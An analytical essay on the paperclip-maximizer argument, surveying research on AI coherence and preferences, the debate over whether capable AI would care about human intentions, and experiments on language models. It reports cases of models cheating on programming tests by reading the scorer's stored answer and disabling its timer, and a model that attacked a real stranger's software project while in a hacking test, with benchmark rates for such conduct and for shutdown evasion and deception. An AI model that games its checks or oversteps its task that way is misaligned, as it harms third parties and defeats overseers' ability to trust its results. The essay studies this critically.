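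The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein tested this idea with a small survey in 2023, which *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) also reports. He recruited 14 people who had worked in neuroscience or machine learning and had or were studying for a PhD, and did not tell them his hypothesis. Some of them listed 60 AI models, animals and other organisms, famous people and institutions. Five others then ranked
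everything on the list by intelligence, and six more ranked it by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single fixed goal would explain its behaviour. Within each category, the entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the other.

Sohl-Dickstein treated the survey as a pilot study. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted the question in different ways. A clever creature may also look incoherent because its goals are harder to work out. A company such as Google does many more things than a thermostat, but it is far better at achieving its goals.

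Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, replaced these opinions with measurements. They gave AI models the same question at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts. *Bias* is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, as when a model always picks the same wrong answer. *Variance* is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They define *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance:

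$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

A score of 0 means all the model's errors are consistent, and a score of 1 means none are. A machine consistently pursuing the wrong goal would score close to 0.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. On all of these, variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical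 surface. As these networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain part of the effect of length. Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and the longer ones were still considerably more incoherent. But length may not be the cause, since a model whose reasoning has gone wrong may take longer to answer. When the researchers allowed the models more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model but Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced it, because the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments do not settle the paper's conclusion.

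Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted under the name RobertM, objects that their measure, error-incoherence (the share of error that comes from variance), has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. Suppose a weak model has an error of 100, 80 from bias and 20 from variance, and a strong model has an error of 5, 1 from bias and 4 from variance. The strong model's error-incoherence is 0.8 and the weak model's is 0.2, although the strong model's answers vary less and are nearly always right. A superintelligence that very rarely made mistakes could score close to 1 and still be extremely good at getting what it wanted.

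RobertM also argued that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. One of the paper's authors replied that two of the three main comparisons showed the opposite, but agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout. The author defended the general approach by arguing that measured trends in small systems have often continued in large ones, and should be a better guide to superintelligence than thought experiments. That may be so, but these trends concern what models do when they fail, whereas the paperclip machine is dangerous because it achieves its goal.

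Hägele and colleagues make an exception. The tasks they studied had correct answers and well-specified objectives. Where the training objective differs from what people want, they worry that this difference would come to account for most of the error as models improve, since the other kinds of error would shrink towards zero. An owner who wants a profitable business but rewards a machine for the number of paperclips has made this kind of mistake.

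Models have become much better at sticking to long tasks. Early language models that ran simulated vending machines forgot their orders and broke down, while recent ones kept increasing their bank balances for a simulated year. AI companies are working hard to improve this ability because customers want systems that can finish long projects. But a model that persists at a task does not necessarily have a single final goal of its own, since it may drop the task as soon as someone assigns another.

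### Whether models have consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because no utility function can represent such preferences. Cycles were rarer in larger models, and made up less than 1% of the cases checked in the largest ones. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models become larger, including some that nobody intended, such as valuing AIs above people.

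Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tried a harder test. Someone who prefers a good holiday to a new bicycle should also prefer a better holiday to that bicycle. They took 100 of the earlier study's outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They asked models to choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, repeating every question 20 times. A model passed for an outcome and an alternative if improving the outcome never made the model choose it less often. The 16 model configurations passed an average of 59.5% of the time, with scores from 10.1% to 80.1%. Yet when the models chose between two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one about 97% of the time.

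Larger models did not do consistently better. The three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored as follows.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models, and the smallest with reasoning beat the largest without it. But reasoning lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%. Models were most consistent about life and species, and least consistent about religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in their training texts.

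The test is strict, because a model can fail by changing one answer in 20, but a model that gives the same answer for all seven versions passes automatically. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest, changed its choices little between versions. The disagreement with Mazeika and colleagues may be smaller than it looks. Three outcomes picked at random usually differ a lot, so a model with only rough preferences can rank them without a cycle, whereas the seven versions require much finer distinctions.

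Even consistent preferences may have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that models choose consistently between outcomes, then offered them outcomes they had ranked highly in return for good work. No model they tested did better work for these rewards than for outcomes it disliked or for no reward. The models may already have been doing their best, or may not have believed the offers. But a paperclip maximizer would work harder for more paperclips if it could and believed the offer, so a model's stated preferences are weak evidence that it has a final goal of that kind.

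## Whether the goal came from an instruction, from code or from training

The objection that a clever machine would know what paperclips are for is much stronger against some versions of the scenario than others, depending on how the machine got its goal. Someone may have asked for paperclips in ordinary language, a programmer may have written the goal in code, or the goal may have arisen by accident during training. People often argue about the scenario without noticing that they are imagining different machines.

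### One factory owner, three machines

Suppose a factory owner wants about five million paperclips a year for offices, and gets a machine far more intelligent than he is. The machine's final goal is to do what he means, and he tells it to make as many paperclips as it can. It checks his order book and warehouse, knows that he hates unsold stock, and concludes that he meant as many as he can sell. It makes five million and asks whether he would like more. This machine treats making paperclips as a sub-goal and checks it against its final goal, so the objection is right about it. The machine might still misjudge what the owner wants, or he might want something terrible, but it will not knowingly turn the Earth into paperclips against his wishes.

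Now suppose a programmer writes the machine's goal before the machine knows anything. The code counts objects that match a template of a paperclip, and the machine chooses the plan with the highest expected count. After a year of study, the machine knows exactly what its owner wanted, but it still compares plans by the count, because nothing it has learned changes the code. *AI risk, new executive summary* gives the example of an AI programmed to filter out spam. The AI may understand perfectly that its programmers also meant "don't kill everyone in the world" and still have no motive to go beyond the part they wrote down.

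A designer could have sensible reasons for fixing a goal in this way. In one online discussion, a commenter imagined an engineer who makes producing paperclips the one priority his machine cannot change. He does this because he does not want to be on call day and night to reboot the machine whenever it wanders off to mop the floors or watch cat videos.

In the last version, nobody writes a goal. The owner's engineers train a neural network on millions of simulated working days, and after each one they adjust it to make whatever it did on good days, when orders went out on time and customers were happy, more likely. The network becomes very good at running the factory, but the engineers have selected it only for its behaviour. If it ends up with a final goal, that could be the owner's prosperity, full boxes, or pieces of wire bent into a certain shape, because all of these occurred together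 on good days. If the goal is bent wire, the machine will still understand the owner perfectly when he tells it to stop at five million. It may even obey for as long as he can switch it off, but following his instructions was never its final goal.

### What the scenario was supposed to show

Yudkowsky has said that he had the trained machine in mind. On his account, the scenario illustrates a failure of *inner alignment*, in which a machine ends up with a different goal from the one its makers tried to give it. Many readers took it as a story about *outer* misalignment, in which the makers give the machine the goal they chose, but chose the wrong one. Yudkowsky now prefers to talk about tiny molecular squiggles, because nobody would assume that someone had asked for those. Training leaves a machine with only a rough version of the goal its makers intended, and what best satisfies that version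 might be a microscopic shape that means nothing to anyone.

A forum that has hosted much of this debate renamed its entry on the paperclip maximizer accordingly. One reader objected that the new name referred to a different idea, because the two stories have different meanings and implications.

Yudkowsky's passing remark in 2003 is too short to show how he thought the machines would get their goal, so the evidence for what he meant is mostly what he said later. In Bostrom's version from the same year, the programmers make a mistake in designing the machine's goal system, which is closer to a goal written in code. In the retellings about a careless boss, the boss asks the machine for paperclips. Someone who has heard only those retellings, and who answers that the machine would know what the boss meant, has understood the story they heard.

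The confusion appears in the forum comment that prompted Bensinger's 2013 essay on the genie that knows but doesn't care. The commenter argued that if the AI does not know that "make paperclips" means "make paperclips without killing anyone", it is not a superintelligence, and that if it does know, its makers can fix the problem by programming it to make paperclips in the way they mean. The second claim treats programming the AI as telling it something, which would work for a machine that already tried to do what people meant. Bensinger's reply, also correct, was about a machine that does not yet try to do anything and whose programmers must express "what we mean" in code.

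Another discussion began with a very short story in which researchers tell an AI to produce paperclips. After making a million, it asks whether they would like it to do something different. They are delighted and trust it with larger tasks, and it eradicates hunger, poverty and death. But it has worked out what people value only because it needs their trust, and it then starts turning everything into paperclips.

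One reader found this inconsistent because the machine understands from context what eradicating hunger involves but supposedly fails to understand a request for paperclips. He parodied it with an AI that hears "Produce some paperclips", stops listening after the first word, and devotes itself to producing. Another reader answered that the machine in the story had understood everything and simply wanted paperclips. A further reply said that no real AI would take its utility function from a spoken command, and that if one did, anyone could stay safe by shouting "I call for my values to be fulfilled!"

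That reply makes the story more coherent, but the disaster no longer follows from the researchers' instruction, so the story needs another account of where the goal came from. One commenter in the discussion suggested that engineers might first train a system for a year on the writings of human culture, and only then add a part that makes decisions. Its goal would be expressed in concepts the system had learned, perhaps including "goodness". The commenter warned that this would have problems of its own. Developers of language models later adopted roughly that order.

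### Barnett's challenge

By 2023 many people were asking whether language models had refuted the old warnings. OpenAI's GPT-4 usually did what its users meant, and it could explain why flooding a house is a bad way to fill a bucket. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should conclude that making AI safe was easier than they had thought.

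Barnett's post was about what MIRI called the *value identification problem*, which is the problem of specifying a function that rates how good any outcome is and agrees closely with human judgement. He warned at the top that he was not accusing MIRI of expecting a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values, but many people read him that way. A machine that understands human values might not give anyone such a function, because it could lie about what it knows or stay silent. Even if people had the function, they might not have a machine that cared about it.

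He thought GPT-4 was well on the way to solving this problem, if "solving" means doing about as well as an ordinary person. It distinguished good outcomes from bad ones fairly reliably, in text that people could read. He expected that programmers would soon be able to describe an outcome to a model, ask how good it was, and use the answer as the value function. He offered to bet against anyone who doubted that models would soon judge outcomes about as reliably as people.

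If Barnett is right, the owner's programmer no longer has to describe a paperclip in code. He can have the machine describe each plan to a language model and ask what the owner would think of it. The model will rate a plan that destroys the Earth very low, so the crudest version of the disaster disappears. A subtler version may remain, because a powerful planner searching for the highest rating could find plans that the model rates highly by mistake, much as Yudkowsky's imagined machine found smileys that its recogniser classified as happy people. Judgement as good as a person's may be good enough for plans a person would think of and still fail on plans picked from billions for their high ratings.

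Barnett's proposal also does not by itself help the owner of the trained machine. If training has given the machine a goal of producing bent wire, it can use a perfect model of the owner's wishes to keep him calm. Barnett accepted this and wrote that his argument left open how to get an AI to care.

### What the earlier texts said

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the difference between making a machine's beliefs accurate and shaping its preferences was central to his thinking on the subject. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the machine's preferences, not just its predictions. Shaping preferences is unreliable even when they are simple, so it is harder and more dangerous when they are complicated.

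Barnett replied that he had never said otherwise, and repeated the sentences in which he had made the same point. The dispute then turned to what MIRI's researchers had written before language models existed.

Some of those texts support Barnett. In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. Soares distinguished the choice of the objective from the part of the system that pursues it, and said the critical work lay mostly in designing a good way to learn values and connecting it correctly to the system's choices. A year earlier, he had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". When Yudkowsky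 asked in a 2016 talk why anyone should expect alignment to be hard, he told a fable about programmers who give a machine the wrong utility function.

Other passages support MIRI, including some that Barnett quotes in his footnotes. MIRI's 2017 research agenda repeated Soares's comparison with people who understand why sex evolved and use contraceptives anyway. It concluded that a system clever enough to work out its intended goals must also "somehow be deliberately constructed to pursue them". The next paragraph added the other difficulty, that writing out those intentions for a machine was implausible, if not impossible, even for simple tasks.

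Yudkowsky's 2007 essay on wishes was the most disputed text. In it, a man in a wheelchair has a device that makes specified outcomes more likely, and his mother is trapped in a burning building. The device does not understand English, so he shows it a photograph of her and asks for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. He had not specified that he wanted her alive, and if he had, he would still have left out that he wanted her unburned. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains a whole human morality.

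Many people read the essay as a parable about AI. In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note saying that the example was not about an AI and that its point was how much information human values contain. One later reviewer of Barnett's post found this denial implausible. Another called such reinterpretations "boring and narrow" and preferred to go by what the essay conveyed to its readers.

Yudkowsky is right that the device in the story understands nothing, so the story cannot show that a clever machine would misunderstand. But it does suggest that anyone who wants a safe wish must first find a way to specify an enormous amount. As Barnett points out, by 2023 a person could specify much of it by referring to a language model.

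The two sides also disagreed about timing. One commenter told Yudkowsky that everyone knew he expected a superintelligence to understand people, and that the question was what machines would understand before they became superintelligent. In 2010 a forum user had written that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky had replied "Well said." Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that machines would handle language so well before they could match people at science in general.

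The texts support Barnett on a narrow point. MIRI's researchers said that specifying human values was a serious problem, and they did not expect a usable substitute so soon. But they had also said all along that a machine could know what people wanted without caring about it, so language models did not refute their main claim. One reviewer of the post thought the whole community had changed its mind between about 2007 and 2023 and was having trouble noticing.

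Barnett later regretted his careless wording and restated his view without the history. He wrote that many people around 2015 worried that an AI would take a goal such as "make as many paperclips as you can" far too literally and pursue it to the extreme. He considers language models general AIs, and they usually carry out instructions as users intend, so that worry, at least, was misguided as applied to them. This restatement is about the first of the owner's machines, and most of his critics could accept it.

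### Asking a model what is good

A reader who tried to mediate between Yudkowsky and Barnett thought they might still disagree about something other than history. In the reader's summary, Yudkowsky sees human values as a small target that a machine's preferences are unlikely to hit by chance, while Barnett thinks a short piece of code can now identify that target by calling GPT and asking it what is good. Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate.

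Someone on MIRI's side replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also short. Nobody thinks calling a stranger solves the problem, so anyone who finds GPT-4 reassuring should explain what it adds. Others thought the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone knows nothing about the machine's situation, thinks far more slowly, and could not follow its reasoning. A language model inside the machine could check every step, using the same knowledge the machine plans with.

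One participant attributed the difference to the order of construction. MIRI had pictured a machine like Bensinger's seed, which gets its goal before it understands people. Developers now start with parts that already contain the relevant concepts, so they can try to use those concepts to specify the goal while they are still building the machine. The participant added that this is hard with present methods because people can't see clearly inside these systems or steer them reliably.

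Bensinger asked for concrete ways in which good language ability would help humanity handle a superintelligence. One commenter suggested making systems reason in text that people can read. Bensinger thought such ideas were worth trying, and noted that MIRI had supported a project of this kind, but he doubted that they solved a major part of the problem. A gloomier reply from MIRI's side called the rise of trained networks very bad news, because people do not understand how they work inside, and the central role of language only slightly good news. It also said that it would not be sane to put a model's predictions of how people talk about morality in charge of a superintelligence. A better goal, it said, would be something like having a low impact on the world, which is not a value that people have. A reader objected that people discuss low impact too, so the training texts contain that concept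 as well.

### What instruction training rewards

A language model begins by learning to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. To predict well, it must learn a lot about what people mean, because what they write next often depends on it. But a model trained only this way will continue a request for help as readily as answer it. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers. People or other models then compare its answers to the same request, and developers often use these comparisons to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

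People usually prefer answers that do what they meant. If the factory owner asks, "Can you tell me how many boxes we shipped?" and a model answers "Yes", it gets a low score. Over many cases, training favours whatever in the model works out intentions and acts on them. One commenter on Barnett's post noted that developers can build the reward model from the language model itself, so the reward model starts out with everything the language model knows. Knowledge of what the owner meant had no influence on the coded machine's goal, but it influences the trained model's goal from the start because it helps to determine which behaviour earns a reward.

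That answers the image of a machine that takes every order literally, but it does not settle what the model finally pursues, because several final goals would lead to the same behaviour in training. The model's goal might be for the owner to get what he wants, or for him to approve of its answers. The model might also have no lasting goal, only a large set of habits. The first two goals lead to the same answers while the owner can check the results, but they can lead to different ones when he can't. For example, if a machine has ruined a batch and can hide it, telling the owner serves his wishes, but hiding it gets the better rating.

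Another commenter proposed a way to think about which goal training would produce. One should ask how complicated each goal is for a machine that already has a detailed model of the world, *W*, and look for the simplest goal that performs well in training. Let *K(g | W)* be the number of bits needed to pick out goal *g* using *W*. Describing the owner's wishes from nothing might take a million bits, but a machine that already understands him might need only 30 to pick out "whatever the owner wants". This is good news for Barnett's side. Unfortunately, "whatever the owner will approve of" is short as well, say 25 bits. If both goals do equally well in training, and each extra bit halves a goal's chances, then

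$$\frac{P(\text{approval})}{P(\text{wishes})}=2^{K(\text{wishes}\mid W)-K(\text{approval}\mid W)}=2^{30-25}=32$$

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether training favours simple goals in quite this way. With 25 bits for his wishes and 30 for his approval, the odds would be 32 to 1 the other way. But the example shows why a machine's understanding of people makes it easier for training to produce a good goal without guaranteeing one. A goal of making endless paperclips would be an odd result of this sort of training. The more likely mistakes are goals similar to the one the developers wanted.

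### The argument in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Its argument is about trained machines, and its fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". Shortly before the book came out, the host of the Clearer Thinking podcast asked Soares why people should not take hope from chatbots that seem to be trying to help. He answered with an analogy to human evolution, as he had in his remarks about contraceptives.

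The book's online supplement states that the machine would know what people meant. In *Orthogonality*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligence devoted to making tiny titanium cubes "could ace a written exam on ethics" without being moved by the answers. They compare it to an alien that could learn to predict exactly which jokes people find funny and still not be amused or see any reason to become so.

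They argue separately that the only preferences training instils especially easily are complex, weird and unintended ones. *Resources for Chapter 4*, another page of the supplement, says the chapter deals with the objection that training would remove such preferences. Training can remove a preference that leads to worse behaviour during training, but it cannot directly remove one that makes a difference only later, such as a preference for approval in a machine that has never had a chance to deceive anyone.

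The supplement also offers an example from existing models. Some chatbots have encouraged users' delusions, such as the belief that the user and the AI are on a mission to save the world, or that the AI is a god. In *AI-Induced Psychosis*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Claude and ChatGPT readily agree that they should not drive people towards psychosis, and can describe how to avoid it. They conclude that the AI knows better and doesn't care. The example shows that a model can state a rule and break it, but there are explanations other than indifference. The model may fail to recognise that the rule applies to this user, just as a doctor who can describe an illness may still miss it in a patient she has been chatting with for hours.

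*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a reply to the book, questions whether trained machines would have such alien motives. Current models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they must grasp concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early. The essay allows that a model can understand these concepts without being motivated by them, but the early grasp still weakens the comparison with evolution. A language model has the concept of helpfulness before anybody rewards it for being helpful, whereas no early human had the concept of reproductive fitness, so natural selection could not make anyone want it directly and could only produce substitutes such as a taste for sugar.

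In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a system has to perform reliably in less important decisions before organisations let it make important ones, and that a system that takes commands too literally would fail at that earlier stage. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

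This argument is strong for machines that misread instructions, and the commercial success of models that read them well supports it. It is weaker for a trained machine that understands its tests and passes them to serve other aims. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this possibility and regard deception as an engineering problem for developers to work on before and after they release a system. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would leave no time for such work. So the two pairs disagree less about whether a machine would understand its orders than about whether people would discover any other aims in time.

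There is no obvious test for whether a model cares about human preferences or merely predicts them. In the discussion of Barnett's post, one commenter asked those who said that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences, without having any, how they knew and what they would expect to see if they were wrong. One person answered that a complete simulation of a human brain would convince him that a machine really cared about something, but that present models work too differently from brains for their behaviour to settle the question. Vojta Kovarik, who shared MIRI's general outlook, gave a more practical answer. He thought that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the difficulty is making powerful ones care *robustly*. Powerful models would have to care about nothing that conflicts with those preferences, extend the preferences correctly to new situations, and keep to them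 under much greater pressure to achieve results. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could build a model that users could not trick into breaking its rules, without relying on separate filters to catch violations.

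## What experiments on language models show

Researchers can test whether a language model knows what its users are trying to achieve and whether it acts accordingly, although they can't yet determine its final goals, if it has any, by inspecting its internals. The original objection assumes that a system that knows the purpose of its task will also act on that purpose. A single system that clearly knew the purpose and disregarded it would show that this assumption doesn't hold for every mind.

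### Cheating on programming tests

Programs sometimes score well on the measure people use to train or test them without doing the intended task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Older examples suit critics of the paperclip scenario because the programs involved knew so little that they were unlikely to take over the world. For example, a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners found an unintended way to collect points, but it had no general knowledge of boats or races, so it could not have known that it was cheating.

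METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, gave OpenAI's model o3 a range of programming and AI research tasks and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). One task was to write a very fast program for a certain calculation. The scoring program had already computed the right answer so that it could check o3's. o3 wrote code that found this answer in the scorer's memory and returned it. It also disabled a step the scorer needed to measure the time, which made its program look almost infinitely fast.

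METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. METR found many tasks on which o3 recognised that it was cheating, but on some others it reliably said that its tricks were in line with what the user wanted.

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR caught it cheating in 0.7% of runs on one large collection of tasks and in about 30% on a set of AI research tasks. On one of those research tasks, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on the research tasks because it could read the whole scoring program, which made loopholes easier to find and perhaps prompted it to try cheating.

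METR tested whether o3 cheated because it took finding a loophole to be part of the challenge. It added different instructions to one task, ran the task 20 times with each, and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces some of the results. With the original wording, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs. When METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, it planned to cheat in 19. The difference could easily be chance, but the request certainly did not help much. In another version, METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, and o3 still planned to cheat in 14 runs. METR admits that this version was contrived in a way o3 could probably detect.

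A critic could also point out that o3 condemned its plan only after writing it. A person asked "Was that what they wanted?" may realise only then that it wasn't. METR has some evidence about what o3 was thinking while it worked. OpenAI ran METR's cheating detector on o3's private reasoning from 2,752 past queries, and gave METR the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 random ones. In the flagged cases, o3 had reasoned about how to exploit the scoring. That rules out an accident, but o3 could have thought about the loophole without considering what the user wanted.

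o3 therefore seems to be a real, if minor, counterexample to the objection's hidden premise. It could tell what its users wanted, it had the skill to at least attempt the task honestly, and it did something else. Pinker's phrase "elementary misunderstandings" does not describe this very well. His confidence in testing fares better, since METR did catch the cheating, and describes it as relatively benign because the resulting programs usually fail in obvious ways.

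METR attributes the cheating to reinforcement learning, which makes whatever earned a reward more likely, including cheating. METR's tests are more like the settings in which developers train models to get high scores than those in which they train models to follow people's wishes. The same thing could go wrong on a larger scale with the factory owner's trained machine. Developers can have another model look for cheating and penalise it, but METR warns that this may also teach models to cheat where the monitor won't detect it, and OpenAI has found that this sometimes happens.

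### A model that attacked a stranger's project

A more serious case arose in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing models' hacking ability. It asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and that the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to get harmful code accepted into an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that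 no harm resulted.

During that run, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas" invented for the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, it was mistaken about the facts, much as Loosemore's nanny is mistaken about happiness, and better information should have stopped it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically writes itself a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with another program imitating the internet so that nobody could be harmed, or stopped it and asked it about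 the situation. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of added information.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, but it continued attacking just as often. Even with all 16 additions, it continued in every run the researchers observed, counting preparations for an attack as well as attempts. It usually stopped only when they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

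Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued attacking in situations where, if asked, they said that a real person would be harmed. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack at all. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in just three models, Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

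One explanation is that these models knew and didn't care, like the genie in Bensinger's essay. Another is that they never applied what they knew to what they were doing. When a model attacked, it explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. A driver absorbed in finding an address may run a red light even though she knows what it means and cares about other people's safety.

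Mythos 5 often did consider whether the maintainer was real, but concluded for bad reasons that he or she was simulated, which was the convenient answer. Absent-mindedness therefore does not fully explain its behaviour. It cited signs that the maintainer used AI programming tools, though many real programmers use them. Sometimes it treated the date, 2026, as evidence that its surroundings were artificial, although Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June of that year. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments they had found, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The longer Mythos 5 worked on the task, the more often it reached that conclusion.

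Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning", and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task, though they say this is hard to establish. Lack of ability does not seem to be the cause, because Mythos 5 made these errors more often than less capable Claude models did. This counts against a reply critics might make, that a machine with such poor judgement is not very intelligent and a superintelligence would reason better. Häggström argued that more intelligent machines will find it harder to believe something false, and Mythos 5 is at least an awkward case for that argument.

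It is also a problem for the simplest defence of the paperclip scenario. In the formula for the paperclip machine's choices, the goal has no effect on the machine's beliefs, but in Mythos 5 the task seems to have influenced what the model said was true. Heylighen and Taylor were right to doubt that knowledge and values are neatly separate. But the objection depends on a machine's knowledge of people restraining its pursuit of a task, and here pursuing the task distorted what the model said about the people.

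Anthropic reported in September 2026 that in four earlier, similar incidents, testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models had reason to trust the testers. AISI's follow-up experiments are more informative about motive because the models continued the conduct after the researchers corrected the false information.

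### Whether newer models behave better

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models through them to see how common this conduct was. They counted how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the challenge. When a model refrained, they looked for the main reason in its private reasoning.

| Model | Attempted to deliver harmful code | Main reason for holding back |
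|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |

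The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did this far less, and mostly held back because they judged the attack harmful or out of bounds. This is what we would expect if the original objection were right. Among OpenAI's models, however, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 usually stopped because the attack seemed too difficult, so its perfect score is less impressive than it looks.

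Both trends are hard to interpret. The newer Claude models were much more likely to raise the possibility that someone was testing their ethics, whereas Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. The newer models may therefore have learned to respect strangers, or only to recognise this kind of test. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have inferred that nobody could be hurt, although the attack was still outside its instructions.

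Another UK AISI analysis found that every model it tested tried to cheat in some hacking tests, with no clear trend as models became more capable. More capable models understand tasks better, so they should cheat less if understanding a task were enough to make a model respect its limits, and more if capability made models ruthless. AISI concludes that cheating depends a good deal on how developers train a model. That fits the orthogonality thesis, though these models cover only a small part of the range of intelligence the thesis is about.

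### Sub-goals nobody asked for

The paperclip machine is dangerous partly because it adopts sub-goals nobody gave it, such as preventing people from switching it off. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), by Yufei He and colleagues, introduced 76 tasks for detecting such sub-goals in language models and examined whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pursue them. The tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, general deception, and strategically pretending to share people's aims.

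Reinforcement learning would plausibly encourage a model to pursue useful sub-goals more than supervised training does, because it rewards results, which many sub-goals help to get, while supervised training teaches the model to imitate good answers. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this by giving the same 76 tasks to 16 successive versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, released from different stages of its training. The model's developers trained it first on example answers, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding.

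Another model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed an unrequested sub-goal, and the researchers counted those that scored at least 0.5. The rate rose at first, then fell well below its starting level.

| Stage of training | Responses with unrequested sub-goals |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After comparisons | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
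| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

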